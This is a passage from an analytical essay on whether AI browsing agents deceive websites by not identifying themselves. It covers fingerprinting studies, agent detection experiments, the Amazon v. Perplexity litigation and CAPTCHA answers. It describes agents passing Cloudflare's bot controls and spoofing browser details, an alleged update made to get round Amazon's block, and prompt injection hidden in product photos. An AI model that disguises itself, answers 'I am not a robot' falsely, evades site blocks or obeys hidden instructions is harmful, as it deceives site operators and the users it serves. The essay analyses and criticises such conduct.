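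The airline can't make this decision if nobody can recognise the agent. The agent's developer can reply that recognisable agents would suffer as Tor users have, and that the woman would be penalised for other people's abusive bots. The figures make that fear reasonable, but it doesn't justify misleading the airline. Singh and colleagues suggest that sites could catch much of the abuse from Tor by looking for high volumes of traffic, without identifying anyone. An airline could similarly limit searches instead of banning agents.

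### Whether the choice of an agent is private

The woman might answer that how she operates her own computer is none of the airline's business. The airline doesn't know whether she uses a password manager or dictates her emails. People make a similar argument about ad blockers. Some tools also reveal sensitive facts about their users, so a site that could detect a screen reader would learn that the visitor is probably blind.

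Tor's designers, Perry and colleagues, list installed extensions and accessibility settings among the properties that sites can use to identify people. An AI agent in Chrome is an installed extension, so announcing it would add to the user's fingerprint. If one visitor in a hundred used an agent, the announcement would give a site log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits of identifying information, which is more than the User-Agent text gave on average in the data of Berke and colleagues. Someone who browses without signing in would therefore have a decent reason not to announce the agent.

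The reason is much weaker once she signs in, because the airline already knows who she is. She may still want to keep her habits private, and she is entitled to if they are harmless. But unlike a password manager, which fills in the details she would have entered, an agent can choose which flights to look at, how many pages to open and what to click, so it may change the visit in ways that affect the site.

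Privacy gives the user a reason not to disclose that she is using an agent, and an ordinary Chrome browser already withholds that information. But it doesn't give the agent's developer a reason to choose signals in order to mislead the airline. Similarly, a survey company that pays for human answers still has an interest in getting them, even if the respondent regards her tools as private. Tor users want to hide their identity from sites. They rarely ask for sites to be misled about what kind of visitor they are, and Tor protects them without doing that.

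### Agents that share one fingerprint

Tor suggests a design in which agents disclose that they are agents but keep their users private. A provider would run browsers on its own servers, all with the same window size, time zone, fonts and reported hardware. Each request would carry the provider's signature, so a site could tell that an agent had sent it. The browser would start every task without old cookies and keep each site's cookies separate, so that two airlines couldn't work out that the same customer had visited both.

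Some of what would make agents as hard to tell apart as Tor users already exists. OpenAI signs the requests from its cloud browser, and Wang and colleagues found that agents shared a browser fingerprint in experiments. OpenAI's signature identifies the provider, not the user. If a million people used the service equally, a site would need about 20 bits of information from other sources to single one of them out. Local agents could identify themselves with a separate signing key for each laptop, but this would remove that anonymity because each key would identify a single device.

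The agent might protect its user better than Tor Browser in one respect. Tor Browser blurs the timing of a person's key presses, whereas an agent doesn't transmit the person's key presses at all. A site would record the agent's typing pattern, which could be much the same for every customer. The requests would still differ, so somebody who asks for a rare route on particular dates may stand out whatever information the browser sends.

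The design would suit the part of the woman's errand in which the agent compares fares on several sites. It wouldn't keep her anonymous when she buys the ticket, because the airline needs a passenger's name. Perry and colleagues make a similar exception for information that users choose to submit. The design would also require more trust than Tor does, because the agent's provider would know both the user and the website, which no single Tor relay does.

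The main obstacle is probably commercial. The agents would share a reputation, so one customer who used them to flood an airline with searches could get all of them blocked. Unlike the Tor Project, the provider would at least know which customer was responsible, and could close that account without naming the customer to the airline.

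## Testing whether a default browser looks like a person

A site can recognise a Tor user by checking the exit relay's address against a public list, but no such list identifies an agent that works in its user's own Chrome. The airline would have to tell the woman from her agent by other means. Three groups of researchers published experiments in 2026 which found that agents behave on a page in ways that people mostly don't. However, none of them reports testing a person and an agent on the same copy of a browser, which is the comparison needed for the flight booking.

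### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a website with a mock flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, and recorded what each visitor's browser sent and what happened on the page. They gave seven agents 1,000 trials each, split equally among the three tasks. The agents were Claude's Chrome extension, the agents in Atlas and Comet, OpenAI's hosted agent, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. In the shop, an agent had to search for keyboards, filter for those under $50 and put the first three in the cart. In the forum, it had to read a thread about chatbots and post a summary. Each trial's web address contained its own random string, so the researchers knew which visitor had produced which data.

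For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 human sessions. The researchers described each session using 418 features of the browser fingerprint and 50 features of behaviour, such as the median gap between key presses, the length of scrolls and the curvature of the pointer's path. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on 80% of the sessions and used the rest to test whether it could label each session as human or as one of the seven agents.

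The labels were scored by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of sessions labelled "Manus", for example, that really were Manus) with recall *R* (the share of real Manus sessions that got the label). For one category, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect score is 1. With humans included, F1 was 0.82 using browser fingerprints, 0.9994 using behaviour and 1.0000 using both.

### Why the browser fingerprints scored 0.82

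The errors behind the 0.82 score came from confusing three agents with one another, so the score does not mean that the browser's details reveal an agent only about four times in five. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's extension shared a fingerprint on the test MacBook. Atlas ran only on that MacBook, while the other two also ran on other machines, so more of the training sessions with that fingerprint came from Atlas than from either of the others. The classifier therefore labelled every session with that fingerprint "Atlas", including those from Browser Use and Claude's extension.

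The human sessions shared no fingerprint with any agent, and the classifier made no errors on categories whose fingerprints were unshared. Taken at face value, this means browser details separated people from agents perfectly.

Wang and colleagues warn that the lack of overlap isn't evidence that people and agents would have distinct fingerprints in practice. The students used their own computers, whereas the agents ran on a few test machines and on the providers' servers, so the classifier could succeed just by recognising the agents' machines.

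Other measurements in the study suggest that a fingerprint depends on the machine, as one would expect if nobody had tried to disguise it. Most local agents produced about as many fingerprints as the number of operating systems they were tested on.

### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

The differences in behaviour were large. This table gives the averages for entering text, in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

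| Visitor | How text got into a field | Gap between keys | Time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Key presses | 120 | 97 |
| Manus | Key presses | 1.4 | 53 |
| Browser Use | Key presses | 5.3 | 10 |
| Skyvern | Key presses, but only for the last 20 characters of a long text | 9.5 | 11 |
| Claude's extension, by default | Software set the field's value | None | None |
| Claude's extension, when told to type | Key presses | 0.6 | 0.9 |
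| Atlas, Comet and OpenAI's hosted agent | Pasting | None between typed characters | Only for shortcut keys, if used |

At the speed of Claude's extension, typing a 300-character forum post would take less than half a second. The gaps between the students' key presses also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed. The students often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

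No agent in this study moved the pointer continuously, whereas the students' pointers moved in curves. When an agent clicked, the site recorded a single pointer movement followed immediately by a click in the same place. Agents also scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus tended to go straight to the element they needed, probably because they could read its position from the page's structure. Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension scrolled down in short bursts, as software that works from screenshots would have to.

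People generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents did, but OpenAI's hosted agent scrolled even further and longer than people. Deleting text didn't clearly distinguish people from agents either. Skyvern would type something, delete it all and type an equivalent, so it pressed the delete key about as often as the students did to correct mistakes.

These findings should apply to the woman's laptop better than the fingerprint findings do, because an extension fills in a field in much the same way on anyone's machine. The exact figures may differ. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the site recorded gaps of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10, probably because the browser processed the key presses in batches. A busier laptop could produce other numbers, but it is very unlikely to produce a human typing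 rhythm.

### What the airline could do with this

An airline can't simply install the classifier from this study. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight booking. Adding browser fingerprints brought all three back above 0.93, but some of that improvement may again have come from recognising the test machines. The scores also count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so the airline can't use them to work out how often it would mistake a customer for a program.

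The airline would also need time to identify an agent. The classifier took about three minutes to reach its best score from behaviour alone, and most agents had finished their task by then. Adding the browser fingerprint cut this to about one minute. A site that wanted to treat agents differently starting on the first page would have to decide on much weaker evidence.

To test defenses that sites already use, the researchers turned on both AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan and ran all seven agents through the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it was probably blocked because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests connected with Claude and Comet, but both agents still finished because those requests came from the companies' servers, not from the browsers doing the tasks.

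By contrast, the researchers' own classifier recognised all seven, though the comparison is a bit generous because they had trained it on those same agents on that same site. They also tested only Cloudflare's free controls. But the result shows that an operator can switch on a setting named "Block AI Bots" and still receive agents that look like ordinary customers.

### Two agents that sent inconsistent details

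On the MacBook, Skyvern falsely reported a New York time zone, a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a standard range of colours where the display had a wider one, and no plug-ins. It did not change the operating system or the font measurements. Wang and colleagues found the same altered values on Linux, so they were probably fixed in Skyvern's settings regardless of the machine.

An agent that does this isn't using a stock browser, and some of what it sends is false, though the New York time zone would be right for the woman in Boston. Whether it is also impersonation depends on why someone fixed the values. They may be meant to make Skyvern pass for a common desktop computer, or only to give the model pages of a consistent size. In the test, they made Skyvern easier to pick out because its fingerprint matched no one else's. Without evidence that someone meant to mislead, the altered values count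 as errors that Skyvern's developers should correct or explain, as Tor's developers explain theirs. Skyvern's code is public, so a judge could look there for the reason.

OpenAI's hosted agent reported Linux in some sessions and a Mac in others. It pasted text by pressing Ctrl+V even when it reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Willison had found a similar contradiction between two of the agent's headers. A site that noticed the shortcut would have good reason to doubt the stated operating system, but the shortcut would not show whether the agent was claiming to be human, because people routinely use Ctrl+V on Windows and Linux.

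### Two more experiments

Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on a site designed to reveal how visitors navigate. On two of its pages, the "submit" buttons looked identical but only one worked. Another page had a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over its panel. The researchers also recorded 30 people and three conventional crawlers, programs that collect pages by following links.

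The crawlers were immediately identifiable. They never ran the page's scripts, and network details alone identified them with an F1 of 1. Agents were harder to identify because they use real browsers. With the crawlers excluded, the average F1 for people and agents was 0.61 from encryption settings, 0.71 from headers, 0.88 from behaviour and 0.97 from all the evidence combined. Request timing gave a perfect score over a whole visit but was nearly useless for the first few requests, and the researchers caution that it may not generalise to other tasks.

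The human sessions were quite easy to recognise, with an F1 of 0.95 from headers and 0.98 from behaviour. But all 30 people used the same laptop, which the researchers provided to keep participants' own network addresses out of the logs, so a classifier could do well on headers by recognising that laptop's browser. Four of the six agents also named headless Chrome in their headers. The header score is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect an agent running as an extension in ordinary Chrome.

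The two studies conflict on how Skyvern moves the pointer. Kang and colleagues found that its pointer travelled much further than any other agent's and called its behaviour human-like, whereas in the other study the pointer jumped from click to click. Different tasks or versions of Skyvern might explain this. The long total distance could also be the sum of many jumps, but the site also recorded an unusually large number of movements. Either way, the airline couldn't treat a moving pointer as proof that the visitor was a person.

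*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a site that already knows its visitor is an agent can work out which AI model controls it. The researchers had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, such as finding a product that matched a description, and tried to identify each model from 41 features of its clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing. The average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The most recognisable model reached 0.96 on one set.

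The researchers also tested how well such a fingerprint works when the control software or the website changes. All the models had acted through the same control software, the program that passes a model's commands to the browser. When the researchers trained the classifier on one such program and tested it on another, with six models, the score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about what guessing would achieve. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, gave scores below 0.30.

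A behavioural fingerprint therefore belongs to a combination of model, control software and website. Developers can change it unintentionally by updating the software. Across the 14 models, Lugoloobi and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a model performed and how hard it was to identify. Their data include no people, so it remains open whether more capable agents act more like humans.

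All three studies suggest that actions on a page can distinguish visitors even if the browser's details don't. Accuracy would probably be lower elsewhere, because two of the studies measured a sharp fall when the task changed, and Kang and colleagues expect one as tasks and agents change. In the woman's booking, her agent would probably share her browser fingerprint but behave differently from her, though this prediction draws on separate experiments.

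### What a shared fingerprint tells the airline

Suppose the prediction is right and the airline sees a fingerprint that people and agents are equally likely to produce. How should this affect its estimate of the probability that the visitor is an agent?

Let *a* be the share of visits made by agents. Let *q* be the probability that an agent's visit shows this fingerprint, and *r* the probability that a person's visit does. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence, the probability that a visit with this fingerprint comes from an agent is

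*aq* / (*aq* + (1 − *a*)*r*).

If *q* and *r* are equal, they cancel out and leave *a*, so seeing the fingerprint doesn't change the airline's estimate.

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 visits, assuming the fingerprint appears in 2% of both agent and human visits. The agent shares of 1% and 20% are illustrations, not estimates of real traffic.

| Share of visits by agents | Agent visits with the fingerprint | Human visits with the fingerprint | Chance that such a visit is an agent's |
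|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 2 in 200, or 1% |
| 20% | 40 of 2,000 | 160 of 8,000 | 40 in 200, or 20% |

The airline could be 99% sure that the visitor is a person in the first case and only 80% sure in the second, although Chrome sends the same data in both. The airline's confidence comes from the mix of people and agents in its traffic. If more customers start using agents, the belief that a visitor is a person becomes less reasonable, even if no header changes. That makes it difficult to argue that the browser's output indicated to the airline that a person was there.

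In practice the two probabilities won't be exactly equal. If people who use agents were twice as likely as others to own this kind of MacBook, seeing one would double the odds that the visitor is an agent, raising the estimate from 1% to about 2%, or from 20% to about 33%. A shop gets a similarly weak clue from a customer's coat, which nobody would call a statement.

A home network address is a stronger clue. Suppose that agents make 2,000 of every 10,000 visits, or 20%, that half of those come from providers' servers, and that all other visits come from home connections. Agents then make 1,000 of the 9,000 visits from home connections, or 11%. So running an agent on the user's laptop makes the airline somewhat more confident that the visitor is human, whatever the developer's reason for choosing the laptop.

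Behaviour changes the estimate much more, because agents and people produce such different records. But a detector with a near-perfect score in an experiment can still wrongly flag many people on a real site. About 93% of the sessions that Wang and colleagues collected came from agents, so the 20% they held back for testing would have contained only about 109 human sessions. By a common statistical rule, finding no errors in *n* independent cases is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, which here is nearly 3%. If agents made 1% of 10,000 visits and the airline wrongly flagged 3% of the human visits, it would flag 297 human visits and at most 100 agent visits.

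Some people would probably be at greater risk than the students were. A customer whose password manager fills in the form, or who dictates because she can't use a keyboard, also enters text without pressing keys. The researchers acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample.

### Looking human and claiming to be human

If two sisters share a laptop and an airline account, the airline can't tell them apart by browser fingerprint. Neither impersonates the other when she checks a fare, because the airline's inability to distinguish them comes from its limited evidence, not from anything they claimed. The same is true of an agent whose fingerprint matches its user's. A perfect match in a test would show that the site can't tell the two apart by fingerprint, but the judge would still have to ask whether the visit conveyed anything false and whether somebody arranged it to mislead.

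A developer who tried to disguise his agent isn't cleared just because the airline recognised it from its typing. He still attempted to deceive the airline, as a man with a badly forged passport attempts to deceive a border guard.

The experiments offer some evidence about intentions. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing agents "do not actively evade detection out of the box". An extension that fills in fields without a key press and jumps from button to button was probably not designed to pass for a person on a site that records behaviour. Adding human-like typing would depart from that default.

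But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because many sites don't record visitors' behaviour. Six agents got past Cloudflare's free controls without imitating human typing, so a developer who only wanted to avoid an ordinary block didn't need to imitate it. A judge would learn more about why the developer chose the user's browser from the company's internal messages than from measurements of the agent's key presses.

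In a better experiment, researchers would install an extension on each participant's laptop and have the person and the agent book the same flight in the same copy of Chrome. They could then measure whether the fingerprints match instead of predicting it, and estimate how many real customers a site would mistake for agents. Until an airline has these figures, it may prefer to ask agents to identify themselves.

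## When the site has asked agents to say what they are

Unlike the airline in the flight booking, which has never told its visitors whether it minds AI agents, Amazon has objected in its terms of use, in direct warnings to Perplexity and, since November 2025, in court. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Perplexity can't claim it didn't know Amazon objected, so the case is a good test of whether an agent's silence becomes deceptive once a site has asked agents to identify themselves.

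### Amazon's terms and warnings

Amazon's Conditions of Use, which cover everyone who shops in its store, require AI agents to identify themselves clearly and not to get round blocks, as Rescorla explains on Educated Guesswork. Amazon introduced a similar policy for its sellers on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026).

Amazon's lawyer gave the company's account of the earlier warnings in a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025 (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). The companies first clashed in November 2024 over "Buy with Pro", a feature for which Perplexity ordered goods through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two sides had settled on terms. It launched Comet in July 2025. In early August, Amazon noticed Comet's agent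 in the store and told Perplexity's chief business officer that agents had to identify themselves. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version of Comet to get round the block.

Amazon sued on 4 November. It alleged in the complaint, which Rescorla quotes, that Perplexity falsely identified the agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome, and that the agent therefore "covertly poses as a human customer".

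A step is missing before "as a result." Comet did send a false product name, as other browsers do to make pages work. But if it had sent the name "Comet" with every request, Amazon still wouldn't have known whether the customer or the assistant was clicking, because people also use Comet by hand. Amazon needed a label that appeared only while the assistant was working. Its stronger complaint is that Perplexity withheld this label after Amazon had asked for it.

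Amazon also accused Perplexity of falsely presenting its requests as coming from logged-in customers. The customers had asked for the purchases and their logins were genuine, so any false representation concerned only who was clicking.

### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Both restrict access to computers without permission. On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continues.

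Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which users' consent wasn't enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own permission. On that view, a customer can't let an agent into her Amazon account if Amazon has told the agent's developer to stay out.

The order doesn't settle whether Perplexity released its August update to defeat a block, so that claim remains Amazon's allegation. PPC Land's detailed account reports no such finding. It does mention the many hours Amazon's employees spent on tools to block and detect Comet, which helped Amazon prove the $5,000 loss the CFAA requires.

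The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold in March while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### Why the appeal court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) goes through the court's reasoning. The court first asked whether Perplexity itself communicates with Amazon's servers. Comet runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages. Its assistant sends screenshots of the pages to Perplexity's servers and carries out on the page the instructions those servers send back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court concluded that Perplexity doesn't communicate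 directly with Amazon's servers.

The court then asked whether Perplexity accesses Amazon by using the assistant as its tool. It decided that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which means a person, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, however advanced. In the court's view, Perplexity didn't enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

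The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the law, its customers might have committed a crime by helping, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this. California's law defines access more broadly, but the court reached the same result because that law also concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

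Rescorla, who listened to the oral argument, finds the question of responsibility less clear. Amazon's lawyer argued that the assistant stops working without its connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be acting alone. Rescorla answers that Perplexity could ship a less powerful model that runs on the user's computer, and he doubts that Amazon would object any less. But he also points out that a developer could send its own commands through a customer's browser, so a request from the user's computer doesn't prove that the user directed it.

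Server location is an even poorer guide to who decided that Comet's agent wouldn't identify itself. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a customer who asks Comet for a pack of batteries is the one accessing Amazon, but Perplexity chooses the User-Agent header. A judge could accept everything the court said about access and still hold Perplexity responsible for misleading Amazon.

### What the court said about the header

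The court discussed the header only as background. According to SCC Online (2026), the court said the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to use a "user-agent string" that would reveal the assistant. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that such a string would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Neither summary gives Perplexity's choice as a reason for the court's ruling.

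This description makes it sound as if Perplexity only left something out, whereas Amazon alleged that Comet sent a string naming Chrome. Concealment might affect whether access was authorised or fraudulent, but the court didn't have to choose between the two descriptions because it had already found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers.

Both companies had argued mainly about access. Amazon compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick, in a passage quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Perplexity answered that Congress had meant to prevent "breaking and entering", according to Levy's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Unauthorized access and impersonation can each occur without the other, so the ruling on access doesn't decide whether Comet's agent impersonated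 a person.

### What remains open

The court ruled only on access under the two computer laws, and only on how Comet worked according to the evidence before it. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Possible claims, according to Ropes & Gray, include breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, in this case Amazon's servers).

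A contract claim can have serious consequences. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from LinkedIn wasn't unauthorised access, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

The ruling may also encourage developers to build agents that are harder for sites to recognise. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their tools visit. Hosted agents make such connections, but OpenAI's and Google's can identify themselves with signed requests. A local agent that sends no identification looks safer under this reading of the CFAA, although it gives the site less information about itself.

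Customers may still face claims. In McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks what happens to Perplexity's users if Perplexity isn't responsible. He worries that people could break the rules of sites whose terms they have never studied, though he also sees why the law might respect a preference that Amazon had stated so clearly. Goldman compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As he understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket-buying software and passed its customers' requests through many network addresses to reduce blocking. Ticketmaster won, so a developer that does more than supply the tool may become responsible for how its customers use it.

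On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint and now claims that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

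At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut some of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). That decision does not settle whether Amazon is right. If the assistant on those devices works through Perplexity's servers, the August ruling would protect it less.

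### Whether Amazon has good reasons to ask

Amazon's main reason for asking agents to identify themselves is security. Kaba points to reports that attackers could use Comet's assistant to steal data, and argues that Amazon can't manage the risk if it can't see which visitors are agents. Many such attacks use prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions for the AI model in a web page or image. Rescorla gives the example of a product photo that makes the agent buy things for the attacker. He argues that this is no worse than a serious security flaw in an ordinary browser, and asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers who handle such flaws badly.

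Amazon could scan product photos for hidden instructions without knowing who is viewing them, and a label wouldn't stop an agent from following one. But a label would help Amazon respond, for example by asking the customer to confirm a large order that an agent had placed to a new address. An agent that had followed a hidden instruction would usually still carry the label, because the browser would add it, not the attacker. Security is therefore a decent reason to want agents identified, but a weaker reason to ban them all. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of the risk limited, according to SCC Online.

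Amazon also wants to control how people shop in its store. Kaba complains that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Rescorla replies that Comet's users prefer its help to the experience Amazon designed, which includes products that sellers pay to promote. The appeal court thought that customers would blame the assistant for a poor experience, since they had chosen to use it. Perplexity has the better argument here, because a customer is entitled to choose slow delivery or to let an assistant choose it for her.

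Advertising is a harder case. Perplexity dismissed the lawsuit as an attempt to protect Amazon's advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs", in a statement quoted by The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. That explains why Amazon might want to keep agents out, but it also gives Amazon a legitimate reason to identify them, since a seller may pay for an agent's click on a promoted product that the customer never saw. PPC Land reports that Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025 and complained about the cost of filtering out clicks that people didn't make. Advertisers have the same interest as a survey company that pays for human answers. That interest would justify asking agents to identify themselves, but not making customers look at advertisements.

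Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). This is roughly true of the requests Comet sends, but the experiments on behavioural fingerprints found that it isn't true of the clicks and typing. The claim also doesn't answer Amazon's point that some of its dealings depend on who is looking at the page.

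### The ad-blocker argument

Rescorla's best argument is that Amazon's reasoning would apply to much more than AI. Suppose a news site forbids ad blockers in its terms and blocks Brave, a browser with a built-in ad blocker. Brave often sends Chrome's User-Agent text, so by Amazon's reasoning the site could sue Brave's maker for failing to identify the browser. Such a suit would assume that a site may use its terms to decide what software its visitors run and that the software's maker is responsible when a user breaks those terms, and Rescorla objects to both assumptions.

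The comparison with ad blockers still holds, although Amazon could point out that an agent searches and places orders on its site, while an ad blocker mostly changes what appears on the user's screen. An ad blocker costs a news site money whenever it blocks an ad, whereas a shopping agent may bring Amazon a sale. If a site's losses were enough to require disclosure, the requirement would apply to people using ad blockers before it applied to people using shopping agents.

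The comparison shows that a site's preference isn't enough to create a moral duty of disclosure. Otherwise a site could demand a list of every extension and accessibility tool its visitors use. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity in the appeal, called the ruling a win for journalism and research on online platforms. A researcher studying what a platform shows ordinary customers has a good reason not to disclose her software, since the platform could then show her something else.

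However, the argument doesn't show that a disguise is honest. If Brave's maker switched to Chrome's name because the news site had turned Brave away, it would be trying to make the site mistake Brave for Chrome. Many people would forgive this, as they forgive Tor for hiding its traffic from a censor, but it would still be deception.

Rescorla says that "poses as a human customer" seems to mean only that Comet's agent does things the way a user would, which he considers the whole point of such a browser. This is a fair answer when an agent only visits a site, but it doesn't cover releasing an update to defeat a block, as Perplexity may have done in August 2025.

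### Asking in the terms, with a block or with a question

A clause in a site's terms is the weakest way to ask, because few visitors read it. If the woman accepted such a clause when she opened her airline account, she may break a promise to disclose by using an unidentified agent. But her silence usually isn't a false statement that she is doing the clicking herself. The airline can't assume that each visitor has read the clause and is answering it by not adding a label, whereas the court in *People v. Meza* could treat the juror's unraised hand as an answer.

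Perplexity's position is different because Amazon asked it directly. After the warnings of August 2025, Perplexity knew that Amazon wanted a label and could expect Amazon to mistake unlabelled visits for human ones. Perplexity can say in its defence that it refused openly, which is closer to Grice's "my lips are sealed" than to a disguise. Amazon's managers knew that Comet's agent wouldn't identify itself, but Amazon's servers still couldn't distinguish the agent's orders from human ones. The open refusal is therefore some evidence that Perplexity was honest with the managers, but it didn't prevent each visit from being mistaken for a human one.

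A technical block makes a site's refusal clear even to people who haven't read its terms. What they do next may or may not be deceptive. A customer who turns off the assistant and shops by hand has accepted the block. A blind customer wrongly blocked because of her screen reader would deceive nobody by getting around it, since the site meant to admit people like her.

But suppose a site blocks an agent by detecting some detail of its software, and the developer removes that detail so that the agent will pass for an ordinary customer. The developer has then created a false impression, even if every remaining header is true. The architect did something similar when she had Tom phone the shop that had refused to serve her. If the detail instead disappeared in a routine update planned before the block, the visit would be non-disclosure. The 24-hour interval that Amazon alleges would be suspicious,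 but the record of changes to Comet's code would be better evidence.

### Ticking "I am not a robot"

An agent has much less room to stay silent when a site asks it a direct question. Many sites show a box labelled "I am not a robot" before they let a visitor continue. Ticking it is an assertion because the sentence has a plain meaning and a tick is an agreed way of saying yes, like a nod. It doesn't matter that software receives the answer, any more than it did with Mahon's cash machine. An agent that ticks the box answers falsely, and a developer who designed it to do so to get past the check is responsible for a lie.

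A site operator who uses an "I'm not a robot" box to keep out programs hasn't agreed to treat the answer as a polite formula, like "Madam is not at home". This is true even though the site may be judging how the pointer moves, which a developer might cite as evidence that nobody takes the words seriously.

The developer might also argue that "I" means the customer, who is human. The Ninth Circuit's view that the user accesses the site with the help of a tool makes this argument seem more credible than it is. The box is meant to establish what is operating the page, and a developer who relies on the other reading has chosen to mislead with a technically true answer.

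The safer course is for the agent to stop and ask its user for help, as Claude's extension does. If the user ticks the box herself, her answer is true. Whether she may then hand the page back to the agent depends on the purpose of the box. If it is there to confirm that a person is present and approves a payment, her answer remains honest after the agent resumes. But if the site plainly uses it to reserve the following pages for people, her answer becomes misleading once the agent takes over.

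Passing a CAPTCHA doesn't always involve claiming to be human. A visitor who picks out photographs of buses demonstrates an ability, but he makes no claim about what he is unless the page presents the puzzle as a way to confirm that he is human. Some checks run in the background without showing the visitor anything, so an agent has no question to answer falsely. It can still deceive the site if its developer built it to imitate human movements in order to pass such a check.

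Rescorla concedes that an agent may claim to be human in some contexts, such as CAPTCHAs, but he treats this as part of what an agentic browser is for. His defence is least convincing here, because a user's right to choose her software doesn't include a right to have it answer the site's questions falsely.

### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with "natural persons" (human beings) so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. When the woman's agent fills in a booking form, it interacts with the airline's software, so Article 50 doesn't give the airline a right to know that the user is an AI. The duty would probably apply if the agent opened a chat with one of the airline's employees.

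The article also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, with some exceptions. That might cover a product review written by an agent, but the mark wouldn't show who had clicked through the rest of the visit.

California's 2018 bot-disclosure law is less clear-cut because its definition of "person" includes companies, so an airline could count as the person misled. But the law prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The woman's agent sends the airline a genuine order with the right passenger and payment, so it doesn't deceive the airline about the content.

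The law also defines a bot as an automated account where all or nearly all of the actions are not the result of a person. The woman's airline account, which she opened and often uses herself, doesn't fit that description well. The law better fits a seller's automated account that poses as a happy customer to persuade people to buy a suitcase.

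## Choosing a baseline and judging eight setups

People usually defend the agent in the woman's Chrome by saying that nobody did anything to hide it. That could mean several things, such as that the developer left the software unchanged or that the agent sends what other browsers send. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. There is a case for treating each of five baselines as neutral.

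### The software as its maker ships it

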